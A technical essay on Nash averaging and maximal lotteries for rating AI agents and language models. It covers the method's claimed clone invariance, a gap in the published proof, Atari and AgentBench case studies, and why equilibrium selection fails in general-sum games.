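An even match has log-odds of 0, a 90% win rate has 2.2 and a 99% win rate has 4.6. Since pᵢⱼ and pⱼᵢ add up to 1, the table is antisymmetric. Elo also uses log-odds, which it assumes are proportional to the difference between two ratings. If one agent wins every match against another, the log-odds are infinite, so the user has to adjust those results first.

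The table then supplies the payoffs of the zero-sum game described earlier, in which two players each pick an agent. Balduzzi and colleagues call it a meta-game, since its actions are whole agents. If one agent has better than even odds against all the others, both players choose it. If the agents form a circle, both players have to mix. Agent i's rating, called its Nash average, is its expected payoff against p\*, the strategy that both players use in the maximum-entropy equilibrium:

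nᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ p\*ⱼ.

No agent can beat p\* on average, so no agent's Nash average is above 0. Every agent that p\* uses has a Nash average of exactly 0, because all the actions in an equilibrium mix tie for best. The method therefore ranks these agents equal first and measures how far the others fall below them.

In the earlier three-agent example, A beats C by 2, B beats C by 1, and the maximum-entropy equilibrium mixes A and B equally. A and B both have a Nash average of 0, and C has −1.5. Other equilibria would give C ratings anywhere from −2 to −1, so the method needs a selection rule.

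### What happens when someone copies an agent

Balduzzi and colleagues demonstrate the method on a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6. The equilibrium gives each agent a probability of 1/3, and all three Nash averages are 0. If a copy of C joins, the table becomes:

| | A | B | C₁ | C₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| **B** | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
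| **C₁** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **C₂** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 |

A and B keep their probabilities of 1/3, and any division of the remaining 1/3 between C₁ and C₂ gives an equilibrium. Entropy is greatest when each copy gets 1/6. All four Nash averages are 0, but the plain row averages are −1.15 for A, 1.15 for B and 0 for both copies, which makes B look like the best agent.

The Nash averages are 0 no matter how the two copies split their probability. In this example, the equilibrium conditions keep the ratings the same, and maximizing entropy only determines the split.

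### The three claimed properties

Balduzzi and colleagues claim that their method is invariant, interpretable and continuous. Invariance means that adding a copy of an agent or task does not change the ratings. The next section qualifies the invariance claim.

Interpretability means the results agree with common sense in simple cases. If every agent's average log-odds against the field are 0, as in a balanced circle, the equilibrium gives all agents equal probability and rates them all 0. If the log-odds are exactly the differences between some set of ratings, as Elo assumes, the equilibrium puts all its probability on the highest-rated agent, or splits it equally if several tie. Each agent's Nash average is then its rating minus the highest rating. Most real tables fall between these cases, and no simple formula describes their equilibrium.

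The continuity claim, that small changes in the data should have small effects, is much weaker than it sounds. The paper's example has three agents and a parameter s, and agent 1 gets stronger as s increases.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 0 | 1 + s | 2s − 1 |
| **2** | −1 − s | 0 | 1 + s |
| **3** | 1 − 2s | −1 − s | 0 |

At s = 0, the agents form a balanced cycle. For s from 0 to 1/2, the maximum-entropy equilibrium is ((1 + s)/3, (1 − 2s)/3, (1 + s)/3), which reaches (1/2, 0, 1/2) at s = 1/2. Above 1/2, agent 1 beats both others, so the equilibrium jumps to (1, 0, 0).

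The ratings jump as well. All three agents have a Nash average of 0 until s reaches 1/2, and just above that point agent 2's falls to about −1.5, the log-odds of an agent that wins 18% of its matches against the best agent. Agent 2's own results hardly change, but agent 1 goes from winning slightly less than half its matches against agent 3 to winning slightly more. Between s = 0.49 and s = 0.51, that share rises from 49.5% to 50.5%, and it would take about 40,000 matches to distinguish either figure from 50% at two standard errors.

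The paper claims continuity only for payoffs. If no entry in the measured table is wrong by more than δ, an equilibrium of the measured table loses at most δ on average to any opponent under the true log-odds. In the example, the equilibrium for s = 0.49 loses at most 0.02 when s is really 0.51. This guarantee is useful to a player who has to pick a team of agents, but it is little help to someone reading a league table, who cares about the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues mention that allowing for random errors in the players' choices gives a more stable equilibrium, but the ratings are then no longer invariant to copies.

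### Agents against tasks

When agents perform tasks instead of playing each other, the meta-game has an agent player, who picks agents to maximize the score, and a task player, who picks tasks to minimize it. An agent's Nash average is its expected score on a task drawn from the task player's equilibrium mixture. A task's difficulty is the negative of the expected score that an agent drawn from the agent player's equilibrium mixture gets on it.

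The table above is small enough to solve by hand. In equilibrium, the agent player chooses A with probability 20/33 and C with probability 13/33, and the task player chooses task 1 with probability 23/33 and task 3 with probability 10/33. Against this mixture of tasks, A and C both average 85.06 and B averages 85, so A and C tie for first place. Task 2 has no influence because the task player wants low scores, and the agents' mixture scores 85.52 on task 2 but only 85.06 on each of the other two.

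Adding the near-copy of task 3 also leaves all three ratings unchanged. The agents' mixture scores 85.27 on it, so the task player gives it no weight. Under plain averaging, adding the same task moved C from last place to first.

### The Atari study

Balduzzi and colleagues applied this version to the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games used as a standard test of learning agents. They took published scores on 54 games for 20 agents, including a human player, a player that moved at random and many variants of DQN, a learning algorithm from DeepMind. They rescaled the scores on each game to lie between 0 and 1, since a point in one game is worth much more than a point in another.

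The task player's equilibrium put weight on only five games: Double Dunk (0.32), Centipede (0.29), Private Eye (0.22), Asterix (0.13) and Montezuma's Revenge (0.05). Five agents, including the human, tied for first place with a score of 0.354. On a plain average over all 54 games, the human scored 0.470 and the best agent 0.755.

The paper concludes that agents had not yet achieved better-than-human performance, and that the collection was skewed towards games that suited them. The tie supports a narrower claim, that no agent in the table beat the human on every game. If one had, the human would have been strictly dominated and could not have appeared in any equilibrium. The tie does not show that the best agents and the human were equally good, since it rests on five games out of 54.

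The study used an ordinary linear-programming solver instead of the paper's selection rule. When a game has many equilibria, the choice of method can matter a great deal. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) tested solvers on zero-sum games built to have many equilibria, and CFR+, an algorithm known for solving poker games, failed to reach the maximum entropy in 94% of them.

In the Atari study the shortcut probably made no difference. Five agents and five games reach the equilibrium score of 0.354, and when the number of agents equals the number of games, the indifference conditions have only one solution unless the scores happen to make some of the conditions redundant. But the agents' mixture scored 0.356 on Pitfall, so a change of 0.002 would have brought a sixth game into contention.

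These results date from 2018. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard collection, so the human could not tie for first place in a table that included Agent57. Marris and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 agents, including Agent57 and MuZero. The human ranked 18th on plain averages, ahead of only the original DQN and the random player. In the game between agents and tasks, four agents tied for first place.

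### Objections to the method

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The equilibrium can only be as good as the data, and it cannot distinguish two tasks if each available agent scores the same on both, however different the tasks are. It also takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to weight the tasks differently. Finally, it takes an adversarial view, which is why they call Nash "a harsh master".

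Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across tasks. In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues showed that on raw Atari scores, the task player would put all its weight on Skiing, because scores in that game are large negative numbers. Rescaling the scores avoids this, but it makes a game's payoffs depend on the best and worst agents in the table.

Their main complaint is that the task player discards most of the evidence. On scores for eight agents and 54 Atari games, the equilibrium used only four games, and four agents tied for first place. When they added a random player and a human, the equilibrium again used four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. Four players tied for first again, with the human replacing one of the earlier agents. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. The task player gave web shopping a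 probability of 0.865, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. The task on which GPT-4 could be matched matters to a user who doesn't know which tasks will come up and fears the worst. But most people consult a leaderboard to learn which model is generally better, and for that purpose one task should not outweigh the other seven, so the objection is strong.

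In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared Nash averaging with nine other methods in a simulation of eight agents and 50 tasks. Each task ranked the agents in a noisy version of a true order, and they measured how well each method recovered that order from a growing sample of scores. The error for the top three agents, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over 10,000 samples, was 0.124 for Nash averaging and between 0.003 and 0.020 for the other methods. With noisier tasks, it was 0.285 for Nash averaging and at most 0.079 for the others. They attribute Nash averaging's larger error to the task player, which favours tasks whose rankings may be far from the true one.

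On real Atari scores, Nash averaging had an error of 0.241, compared with 0.033 for Elo. Plain averaging had an error of 0.242, even though it uses every game. This test is less informative than the simulation because Atari agents have no known true order. Balduzzi and colleagues instead used the ranking that disagreed least with the 57 games taken together, and a method that ignores most of the games by design is likely to do badly by that standard.

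### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues' 2023 alternative treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Only the order matters, so scores don't need rescaling. A voting rule then combines the rankings, and the user can choose the rule for its known properties.

The rule they favour, called maximal lotteries, is closely related to Nash averaging. For each pair of agents, it counts the tasks on which the first does better and subtracts the number on which the second does better. These margins are the payoffs of a symmetric zero-sum game in which both players choose agents, and an equilibrium determines the winners. According to Marris and colleagues, Nash averaging is in effect a rediscovery of this rule, which dates from the 1960s, and extends it to payoffs of any kind.

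The paper's example is a contest with five events. A beats B in four of them, and C beats A in three and B in three. The margins are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| **B** | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C beats each of the others head to head, so both players choose it and it wins. Elo rates A and C equally, because each comes out ahead in six of its ten comparisons. In the game of margins, neither player picks the events, so all five count. On the Atari scores for eight agents, this rule and eight other voting methods all ranked Rainbow, a DQN variant, first, whereas Nash averaging had produced a four-way tie.

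Voting has its own drawbacks. It ignores the size of a win, so a narrow lead on two tasks outweighs a huge deficit on a third. It also brings back sensitivity to copied tasks. In the earlier table of three tasks, A finishes ahead of both B and C on tasks 1 and 2 and behind them on task 3, so A wins the vote. Once the near-copy of task 3 votes as well, every pair of agents is tied at two tasks each. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately because they want users to be able to give a task more weight, which a method that ignores copies doesn't allow.

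## Are these ratings really unaffected by duplicated agents?

Adding a copy of an agent leaves the ratings unchanged when the meta-game has only one equilibrium. When it has several, a copy can change the ratings and even reverse the order of two agents. Balduzzi and colleagues overlook this case in their proof of invariance.

### What the paper proves

Their formal definition concerns the equilibrium weights. It starts with a table of n agents in which no other agent has the same results as agent n, then adds a copy of agent n that gets the same results against everyone else and ties with the original. A method of choosing weights is invariant if agents 1 to n − 1 keep their weights and agent n and its copy each get half of pₙ, agent n's original weight. The ratings then stay the same, because agent n and its copy together contribute to each rating what agent n contributed before.

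The proof rests on a lemma with two parts:

- **Splitting.** If p is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, dividing pₙ between agent n and its copy in any proportion gives an equilibrium strategy of the larger game.
- **Merging.** If p′ is an equilibrium strategy of the larger game, adding together the weights of agent n and its copy gives an equilibrium strategy of the original game.

Agent i earns Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ against p. The value of the game is 0, so p is an equilibrium strategy exactly when this sum is at most 0 for every agent i. Splitting or merging the weights of two identical agents doesn't change any of these sums, and the copy's sum equals agent n's.

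The printed proof has the sign the wrong way round. It requires every sum to be at least 0, when it should be at most 0. This makes no difference in a balanced circle, where all the sums are 0. But in the earlier example, where A and B draw, A beats C by 2 and B beats C by 1, the printed condition would rule out the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2, 0), against which C earns −1.5, and allow (0, 0, 1), a team made up entirely of the weakest agent. The same argument works once the sign is corrected.

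The real gap in the proof is that Balduzzi and colleagues never show that the maximum-entropy equilibrium of the original game corresponds to the maximum-entropy equilibrium of the larger game. Their lemma is about equilibria in general, but Nash averaging uses the maximum-entropy one. After the lemma, they add only that the argument extends to other agents and to several copies, and they treat invariance as proved.

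### When the original equilibrium is unique

Suppose the original game has only one equilibrium strategy, p. By the merging part of the lemma, every equilibrium strategy of the larger game becomes p when we add the two copies' weights. Agents 1 to n − 1 therefore keep their weights, and the only choice left is how to divide pₙ between the copies. The maximum-entropy equilibrium divides it equally, as the definition of invariance requires.

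The balanced circle that the paper uses to illustrate invariance has a unique equilibrium, so copying C there is harmless.

### When there are several equilibria

Dividing pₙ equally between two copies replaces the term −pₙ ln pₙ in the entropy with two terms of −(pₙ/2) ln(pₙ/2), which add up to −pₙ ln pₙ + pₙ ln 2. The maximum-entropy equilibrium of the larger game therefore corresponds to the equilibrium of the original game with the greatest value of

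H(p) + pₙ ln 2.

The extra term favors equilibria that put more weight on the copied agent. It doesn't affect which equilibrium is selected if they all give that agent the same weight, but otherwise it can.

In the three-agent game, C's Nash average is −1.5 because the maximum-entropy strategy weights A and B equally. Now add a copy of A.

| | A₁ | A₂ | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A₁** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
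| **A₂** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Any mixture of the first three agents is now an equilibrium strategy, and entropy is greatest when each has a weight of 1/3. The two copies of A have a combined weight of 2/3, where A alone had 1/2. C's Nash average falls to −(2 + 2 + 1)/3 = −5/3. If we copy B instead of A, C's average rises to −4/3. Minimizing the sum of squared probabilities has the same problem, because it also gives equal weight to the three tied agents.

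With a fourth agent, D, the order can change as well. Suppose A beats D by 1, B beats D by 2, and C and D draw.

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **C** | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Only A and B can appear in an equilibrium, because A would earn a positive amount against any strategy that used C or D. The ratings of C and D depend on which of the top two agents someone has copied.

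| | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No copies** | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| **A entered twice** | −5/3 | −4/3 |
| **B entered twice** | −4/3 | −5/3 |

More copies have a larger effect. With nine identical entries of B, their combined weight is 0.9, so C's rating is −1.1 and D's is −1.9. Anyone can put C above D by entering B repeatedly, which is the kind of manipulation that Nash averaging is supposed to prevent.

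The lemma still limits how much copies can change the ratings. Merging the copies always gives an equilibrium of the original game, so the new ratings are ones that some original equilibrium would have produced. In the three-agent game, C's rating therefore stays between −2 and −1 however many copies are added. An agent that appears in at least one equilibrium also keeps first place, because equilibria are interchangeable and so it earns exactly 0 against every equilibrium strategy. Copies can change only the ratings of agents that appear in no equilibrium.

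### What later papers say

The nearest published statement of the problem is in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its example gives a player two actions, A and B, and clones B until there are b versions of it. The maximum-entropy strategy then gives the versions of B a combined weight of b/(1 + b) instead of 1/2. The paper uses this example to explain why Shannon entropy is unsuitable for selecting equilibria in games with more than two players, and it proposes a measure that counts a group of clones as one action. That measure would also repair Nash averaging. Yet the paper describes clone invariance as guaranteed in two-player zero-sum games.

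In the same year, Marris and colleagues also list Nash averaging as clone-invariant. They observe that ratings based on Nash equilibria would be consistent "provided one could reliably select for the same equilibrium each time". That is the right condition, but maximizing entropy doesn't meet it. Lanctot and colleagues had earlier attributed the method's resistance to clones to "properties of Nash equilibria", but only the set of equilibria has this resistance, not the rule that picks one.

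Voting theorists had already stated the property in a form that avoids the problem, in their work on maximal lotteries. These are the probability distributions over candidates that are equilibrium strategies in the game of margins described earlier. Germain Kreweras proposed them in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, treat the entire set of maximal lotteries as the outcome. Their clones need only have the same relationship to each of the other candidates, so one clone may beat another. Their version of clone invariance requires the possible probabilities of the other candidates to stay the same after cloning, and they prove that maximal lotteries satisfy it. They also prove that, among probabilistic voting rules that meet some basic conditions, maximal lotteries is the only one that satisfies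 both a stronger form of clone invariance and the requirement that a lottery chosen by two separate electorates is also chosen when they merge.

The result does not carry over to a rule that picks the most random lottery from the set. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, describe cloning as leaving the other candidates' probabilities unchanged. That is correct when there is a single maximal lottery, but when there are several, it holds only for the set as a whole.

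### When is the equilibrium unique?

Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1997) proved in *A Theorem on Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that odd-integer payoffs between different actions guarantee a unique equilibrium. In an election with an odd number of voters, none of whom ranks two candidates equally, the margin between any two candidates is odd, so there is exactly one maximal lottery. The margins in the five-event contest described earlier, for example, were 3, 1 and 1.

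The theorem follows from an argument about odd and even numbers. Let S be the set of actions that appear in at least one equilibrium, and let m be its size. Each action in S earns 0 against every equilibrium strategy p, so Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ = 0 for every i in S.

Whether the determinant of a table of integers is odd or even depends only on which entries are odd. The entries off the diagonal are all odd, so we can replace them with 1s, and the new table has determinant m − 1 or 1 − m. If m is even, the original determinant is therefore odd, so it isn't zero and the equations have no solution except p = 0. That isn't a strategy, so m must be odd. Leaving out any one action then gives a table with an even number of actions and a non-zero determinant, so all solutions of the full equations are multiples of one another, and only one of them has probabilities that add up to 1.

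An odd number of voters guarantees a unique maximal lottery, but an even number can also have one. In a 900-voter example from *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), one candidate beats both of the others, so the only maximal lottery chooses that candidate for certain. Likewise, duplicating agents does not change Nash averaging's ratings whenever one agent has better than even odds against every other.

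The theorem does not apply directly to Nash averaging, because log-odds are generally not integers. However, two agents cannot tie exactly if each pair plays an odd number of matches with no draws.

### How much does the gap matter?

When agents play each other many times, the gap rarely matters. Two equally strong agents split 10 matches evenly about 25% of the time, but 100 matches only about 8% of the time. Even a tie matters only if it involves agents that appear in an equilibrium.

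Large data sets often have a clear winner. Khalaf and colleagues found that the maximal lottery for votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the data sets that Lanctot and colleagues examined, Rainbow beat every rival head to head on Atari, and GPT-4 did the same on AgentBench. Both have an even number of tasks, so ties were possible, but the maximal lottery was still unique because each data set had an outright winner.

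When two leaders are nearly tied, measurement error affects the ratings more than copying does. In the four-agent game, if A wins slightly more than half its matches against B, the equilibrium uses only A, and C's rating is −2 and D's is −1. If B is slightly ahead, C's and D's ratings swap. A single match between A and B can therefore change the ratings more than any number of copies.

Duplicated agents are more likely to affect ratings based on small data sets. In the earlier example, the votes of four tasks left every pair of agents tied, so all the margins are 0 and every lottery is maximal. The maximum-entropy lottery gives each of the three agents a probability of 1/3, but if one agent enters twice, its two copies have a combined probability of 1/2.

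Rescaling each task's scores to run from 0 to 1 can also create exact ties that were not in the raw scores. If one agent is the best at every task, it then scores 1 on all of them, and the task player cannot push the result below 1 with any mixture. All mixtures of tasks are therefore optimal, and the maximum-entropy one weights the tasks equally. Each agent's Nash average is then its plain average over the rescaled tasks, so copying a task distorts it, which the method was supposed to prevent.

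Suppose the rescaled scores are as follows.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Nash average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **X** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Y** | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Z** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Adding a copy of task 1 changes the averages to 0.4 for Y and 0.2 for Z, and copying task 2 instead swaps them. This only requires one agent to lead on every task, not a coincidence in the raw scores. If GPT-4 had also come first on web shopping in AgentBench, Nash averaging would have rated the other models by their plain averages over the eight rescaled tasks.

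## Why does the argument fail for general-sum games?

The first three steps of the zero-sum proof depend on the players' interests being opposed, and each can fail when those interests partly align. These steps show that the game has a single value, that its equilibria are pairs of optimal strategies, and that the set of equilibria is convex. Only the fourth step, that entropy has one maximum on a convex set, holds for any payoffs.

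### Equilibria can pay different amounts

Drivers who both keep left get 1 each, and drivers who both toss coins expect 1/2, so the road game has no single value. The zero-sum proof relies on a player who can't gain by switching also being unable to hurt the opponent by switching, since one player's loss is the other's gain. But in the road game, when both drivers keep left, either could cut the other's payoff from 1 to 0 by switching sides, and the only deterrent is that their own payoff would fall by the same amount.

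An equilibrium strategy can therefore guarantee very little. In the stag hunt, hunting stag guarantees only 0, even though both players hunting stag is the equilibrium with the highest payoff. For general-sum games, the first step of the argument gives only an inequality. Each player's equilibrium payoff is at least what that player could guarantee alone, because otherwise the player would switch to the safer strategy.

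The second step fails for the same reason. Whether a driver should keep left depends on what the other driver does, so the equilibria are not interchangeable.

### The equilibria need not form a convex set

Take the two pure equilibria of the stag hunt, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. At the point halfway between them, each hunter chooses stag with probability 1/2. Against such a partner, hunting stag yields 4 × 1/2 = 2 on average and hunting hare yields 3, so both hunters would rather switch to hare. The midpoint is not an equilibrium, and the set of equilibria is not convex. (The midpoint of the road game's two conventions happens to be an equilibrium, but a point a quarter of the way along is not.)

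A little algebra shows where the opposition of interests comes in. Let Aᵢⱼ be the row player's payoffs and Bᵢⱼ the column player's. The strategies x and y form an equilibrium exactly when there are two numbers u and w that meet these conditions:

- No row earns more than u against y, so Σⱼ Aᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ u for every i.
- No column earns more than w against x, so Σᵢ xᵢBᵢⱼ ≤ w for every j.
- The players' total payoff is at least u + w, so u + w ≤ Σᵢⱼ xᵢ(Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ)yⱼ.

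The first two conditions mean that the first player cannot get more than u, and the second cannot get more than w, by changing strategy. If their payoffs add up to u + w, both players must already be getting the most they can.

In a zero-sum game, every Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ is 0, so the last condition becomes u + w ≤ 0. All the conditions are linear, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. In a general-sum game, the last condition contains the products xᵢyⱼ, and averaging two solutions can violate it. The hunters' total payoff is 8 when both hunt stag and 6 when both hunt hare, but only 5 at the midpoint, because half the time they choose different animals and get 3 between them. Each hunter's best reply at the midpoint earns 3, so the condition requires a total of at least 6.

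The convexity of the equilibrium set in zero-sum games has a practical use. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies how an algorithm can learn to play from records of expert play. In one test, two agents raced to a goal on a three-by-three grid. Experts who played an average of several equilibria visited more positions, and simple imitation made smaller errors when it learned from them. The average was still an equilibrium because the race is a zero-sum game. In a stag hunt, averaging the equilibrium where both players hunt stag with the one where both hunt hare usually doesn't give an equilibrium, so an algorithm that imitated the average would learn to play badly.

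The equilibria of a two-player general-sum game keep some of this structure. If we fix the set of actions that each player may use and require all of them to be best responses, the products disappear and the conditions are linear again. The set of equilibria is therefore a finite collection of convex pieces, and entropy has a single maximum on each piece. In the stag hunt, the pieces are three separate points. The proof of uniqueness fails because two pieces can have the same maximum entropy.

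### Maximum entropy is also a poor guide

Balduzzi and colleagues claimed a unique maximum-entropy equilibrium only for zero-sum games. Even when a general-sum game has one, there is often little reason to play it. In the road game, the maximum-entropy rule selects the coin toss, which gives each driver half the payoff of either convention. With ten lanes, both drivers choose a lane at random under this rule. They match one time in ten, so each has an expected payoff of 0.1, compared with 1 if they agreed on any lane.

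In almost every general-sum game with two or more pure equilibria, the maximum-entropy rule selects none of them. A pure equilibrium has an entropy of 0, so the rule never selects one if the game also has an equilibrium in which somebody randomizes. By the theorem of Gul and colleagues, a generic game with two or more pure equilibria always has such an equilibrium.

In a zero-sum game, this preference for randomness does not lower either player's equilibrium payoff, but the argument from indifference fails in the driving game. A person with no view about which side of the road is better might reasonably want an even lottery between both drivers keeping left and both keeping right. If each driver tosses a coin independently, however, they collide half the time. The drivers would need a shared signal to get the lottery they want. Allowing such signals also makes the set of equilibria convex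 again, as a later section explains.

### Chicken

The game of Chicken shows both problems. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below come from *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

| | Swerve | Straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −12, −12 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose one driver swerves with probability q. The other then expects −(1 − q) from swerving and q − 12(1 − q) from going straight. These are equal when q = 11/12. If both drivers swerve with that probability, each expects −1/12, and they crash on average once in 144 encounters.

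In the mixed equilibrium, each driver's strategy has an entropy of 0.287, for a total of 0.574. The pure equilibria have zero entropy, so the mixed one is the unique maximum. It is also a reasonable choice, because it treats the drivers alike and is much better for the driver who would otherwise always swerve.

Each driver now has two copies of "straight", such as "straight in first gear" and "straight in second gear", with the same payoffs.

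| | Swerve | Straight 1 | Straight 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight 1** | 1, −1 | −12, −12 | −12, −12 |
| **Straight 2** | 1, −1 | −12, −12 | −12, −12 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver still swerves with probability 11/12, and dividing the remaining 1/12 equally between the two copies raises the total entropy to 0.689. In each lopsided equilibrium, the driver who goes straight can now choose either copy with equal probability, which gives a total entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The two lopsided equilibria therefore both have the maximum entropy, so the maximum is no longer unique. The selected behaviour has also changed from both drivers nearly always swerving to one always swerving and the other never swerving.

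The entropies are close here, but the gap grows with more copies of "straight". With ten copies, the lopsided equilibria each have an entropy of 2.303, and the mixed one has 0.957. Copying "swerve" instead has the opposite effect because it raises the entropy of the mixed equilibrium more than that of the lopsided ones.

According to the paper, the copies make the mixed equilibrium the one with the least entropy. That is true only if players in the lopsided equilibria divide their probability equally between the copies. The driver who goes straight could also use one copy every time, which would leave the entropy at 0.

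A driver can exploit the rule by copying an action on their own side only. If the row driver has two versions of "straight" and the column driver has one, the mixed equilibrium has an entropy of 0.631, the equilibrium in which the row driver goes straight has 0.693, and the one in which the column driver goes straight has 0. The maximum is again unique, so the rule selects the equilibrium in which the row driver goes straight, and the row driver's expected payoff rises from −1/12 to 1.

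Copies can do only limited damage to Nash averaging in a zero-sum game. In Chicken, merging the copies still gives an equilibrium of the original game, but the original equilibria give a driver a payoff of −1, −1/12 or 1, so this barely limits the effect a copy can have.

### Usually unique, but not reliably

Exact ties for maximum entropy are still rare in games with arbitrary payoffs. Almost every finite game has a finite number of equilibria, so at least one has the greatest entropy, and two share that maximum only by coincidence.

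If a symmetric game has an equilibrium in which the players use different strategies, swapping their strategies gives another equilibrium with the same entropy. In a zero-sum game, the set of equilibria is convex, so the midpoint between these two is also an equilibrium, and it has higher entropy. In a general-sum game, the midpoint need not be an equilibrium, so the two can tie for maximum entropy, as they do in Chicken with copies.

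The selected equilibrium can also jump after a tiny change in the payoffs. If the second version of "straight" gave its user a payoff 0.001 lower in every case, nobody would use it, and the rule would go back to selecting the equilibrium in which both drivers swerve 11 times out of 12. Equilibria can jump in zero-sum games too, but the payoff a player can guarantee hardly changes. In Chicken, the jump changes a driver's expected payoff between −1/12 and either 1 or −1.

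The maximum-entropy equilibrium can jump even when no strategy is copied. Suppose each hunter's share of the stag is worth s and a hare is still worth 3. For any s above 3, each hunter in this equilibrium chooses stag with probability 3/s, which rises as the stag loses value and reaches 0.99 at s = 3.03. If s falls to 2.97, hare becomes the better choice whatever the partner does, and the probability drops to 0.

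### Finding an equilibrium is hard

The efficient two-stage method for zero-sum games does not work for general-sum games, and the difficulty begins with finding any equilibrium at all.

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the relevant class of problems, PPAD, in 1991. It consists of search problems in which an argument about paths guarantees a solution. The argument resembles following a route through a finite network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street in and one street out. A route that starts at a junction with a street out but none in can never visit the same junction twice, so it must eventually reach a dead end. But the network may have exponentially many junctions, and following the route may take far too long. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games, follows a path of this kind from one pair of strategies to the next, and in the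 worst case the path is exponentially long.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an equilibrium in a game with four or more players is PPAD-complete. This means that the problem is in the class PPAD and that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. Two further papers soon proved the same for three players, and Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved it for two. They also showed that, with n actions per player, it is still PPAD-complete to find an approximate equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than 1/n by switching strategies.

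To apply a selection rule, we must find an equilibrium and know that no other does better by the rule's standard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that several questions of this type are NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) strengthened these results in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* with a single construction that translates a logical formula into a two-player game.

The starting point is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", and all of them have to hold. A fast algorithm for this problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class NP. In the game, both players have the same four types of action:

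- **Literals**, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₁ is false". Two literals pay 1 each, unless they contradict each other, in which case they pay −2 each.
- **Variables.** An action of this type does well against an opponent who too rarely plays a literal for that variable.
- **Clauses.** An action of this type does well against an opponent who never plays a literal that makes the clause true.
- **A default action**, which pays 1 against anything other than itself and 0 against itself. Any other action pays −2 against it.

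If both players choose the default, each gets 0 and neither can gain by switching, so this is always an equilibrium. In every other equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random among the n literals of an assignment that makes the formula true, and each gets 1. If the assignment left some clause false, each player would gain by switching to that clause.

Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, whether it has one that gives the players at least a given payoff, or whether any equilibrium uses a given action. Counting the equilibria is harder, because it amounts to counting the assignments that make a Boolean formula true.

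The same game shows that finding the maximum-entropy equilibrium is NP-hard. The default equilibrium has entropy 0, and every other equilibrium has entropy 2 ln n. For any formula with at least two variables, finding the maximum-entropy equilibrium therefore shows whether the formula can be true. Several equilibria can also tie for the maximum entropy. The formula "x₁ or x₂" is true under three assignments, so its game has three equilibria with the maximum entropy of 2 ln 2.

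Many computational problems about Nash equilibria remain NP-hard even in symmetric games where the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1, according to *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019).

These results concern the worst case for large games, and they apply equally to selecting the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Small games are manageable. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compute the maximum-entropy symmetric equilibrium of a two-player game using a yes-or-no variable for each action that records whether the equilibrium leaves that action out. Once these variables are fixed, the remaining problem is convex, so the search is over sets of actions. With ten actions there are only 1,023 sets, but with 50 there are about 10¹⁵, and a solver has to rule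 out most of them without checking each one.

### Why "two-player" matters

A zero-sum game does not always have a unique maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium. Adding a player can turn any game into a zero-sum game, an observation Chen and colleagues credit to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

Suppose a landowner has to pay for whatever the two stag hunters receive and has no decision to make.

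| Hunters' choices | First hunter | Second hunter | Landowner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both stag** | 4 | 4 | −8 |
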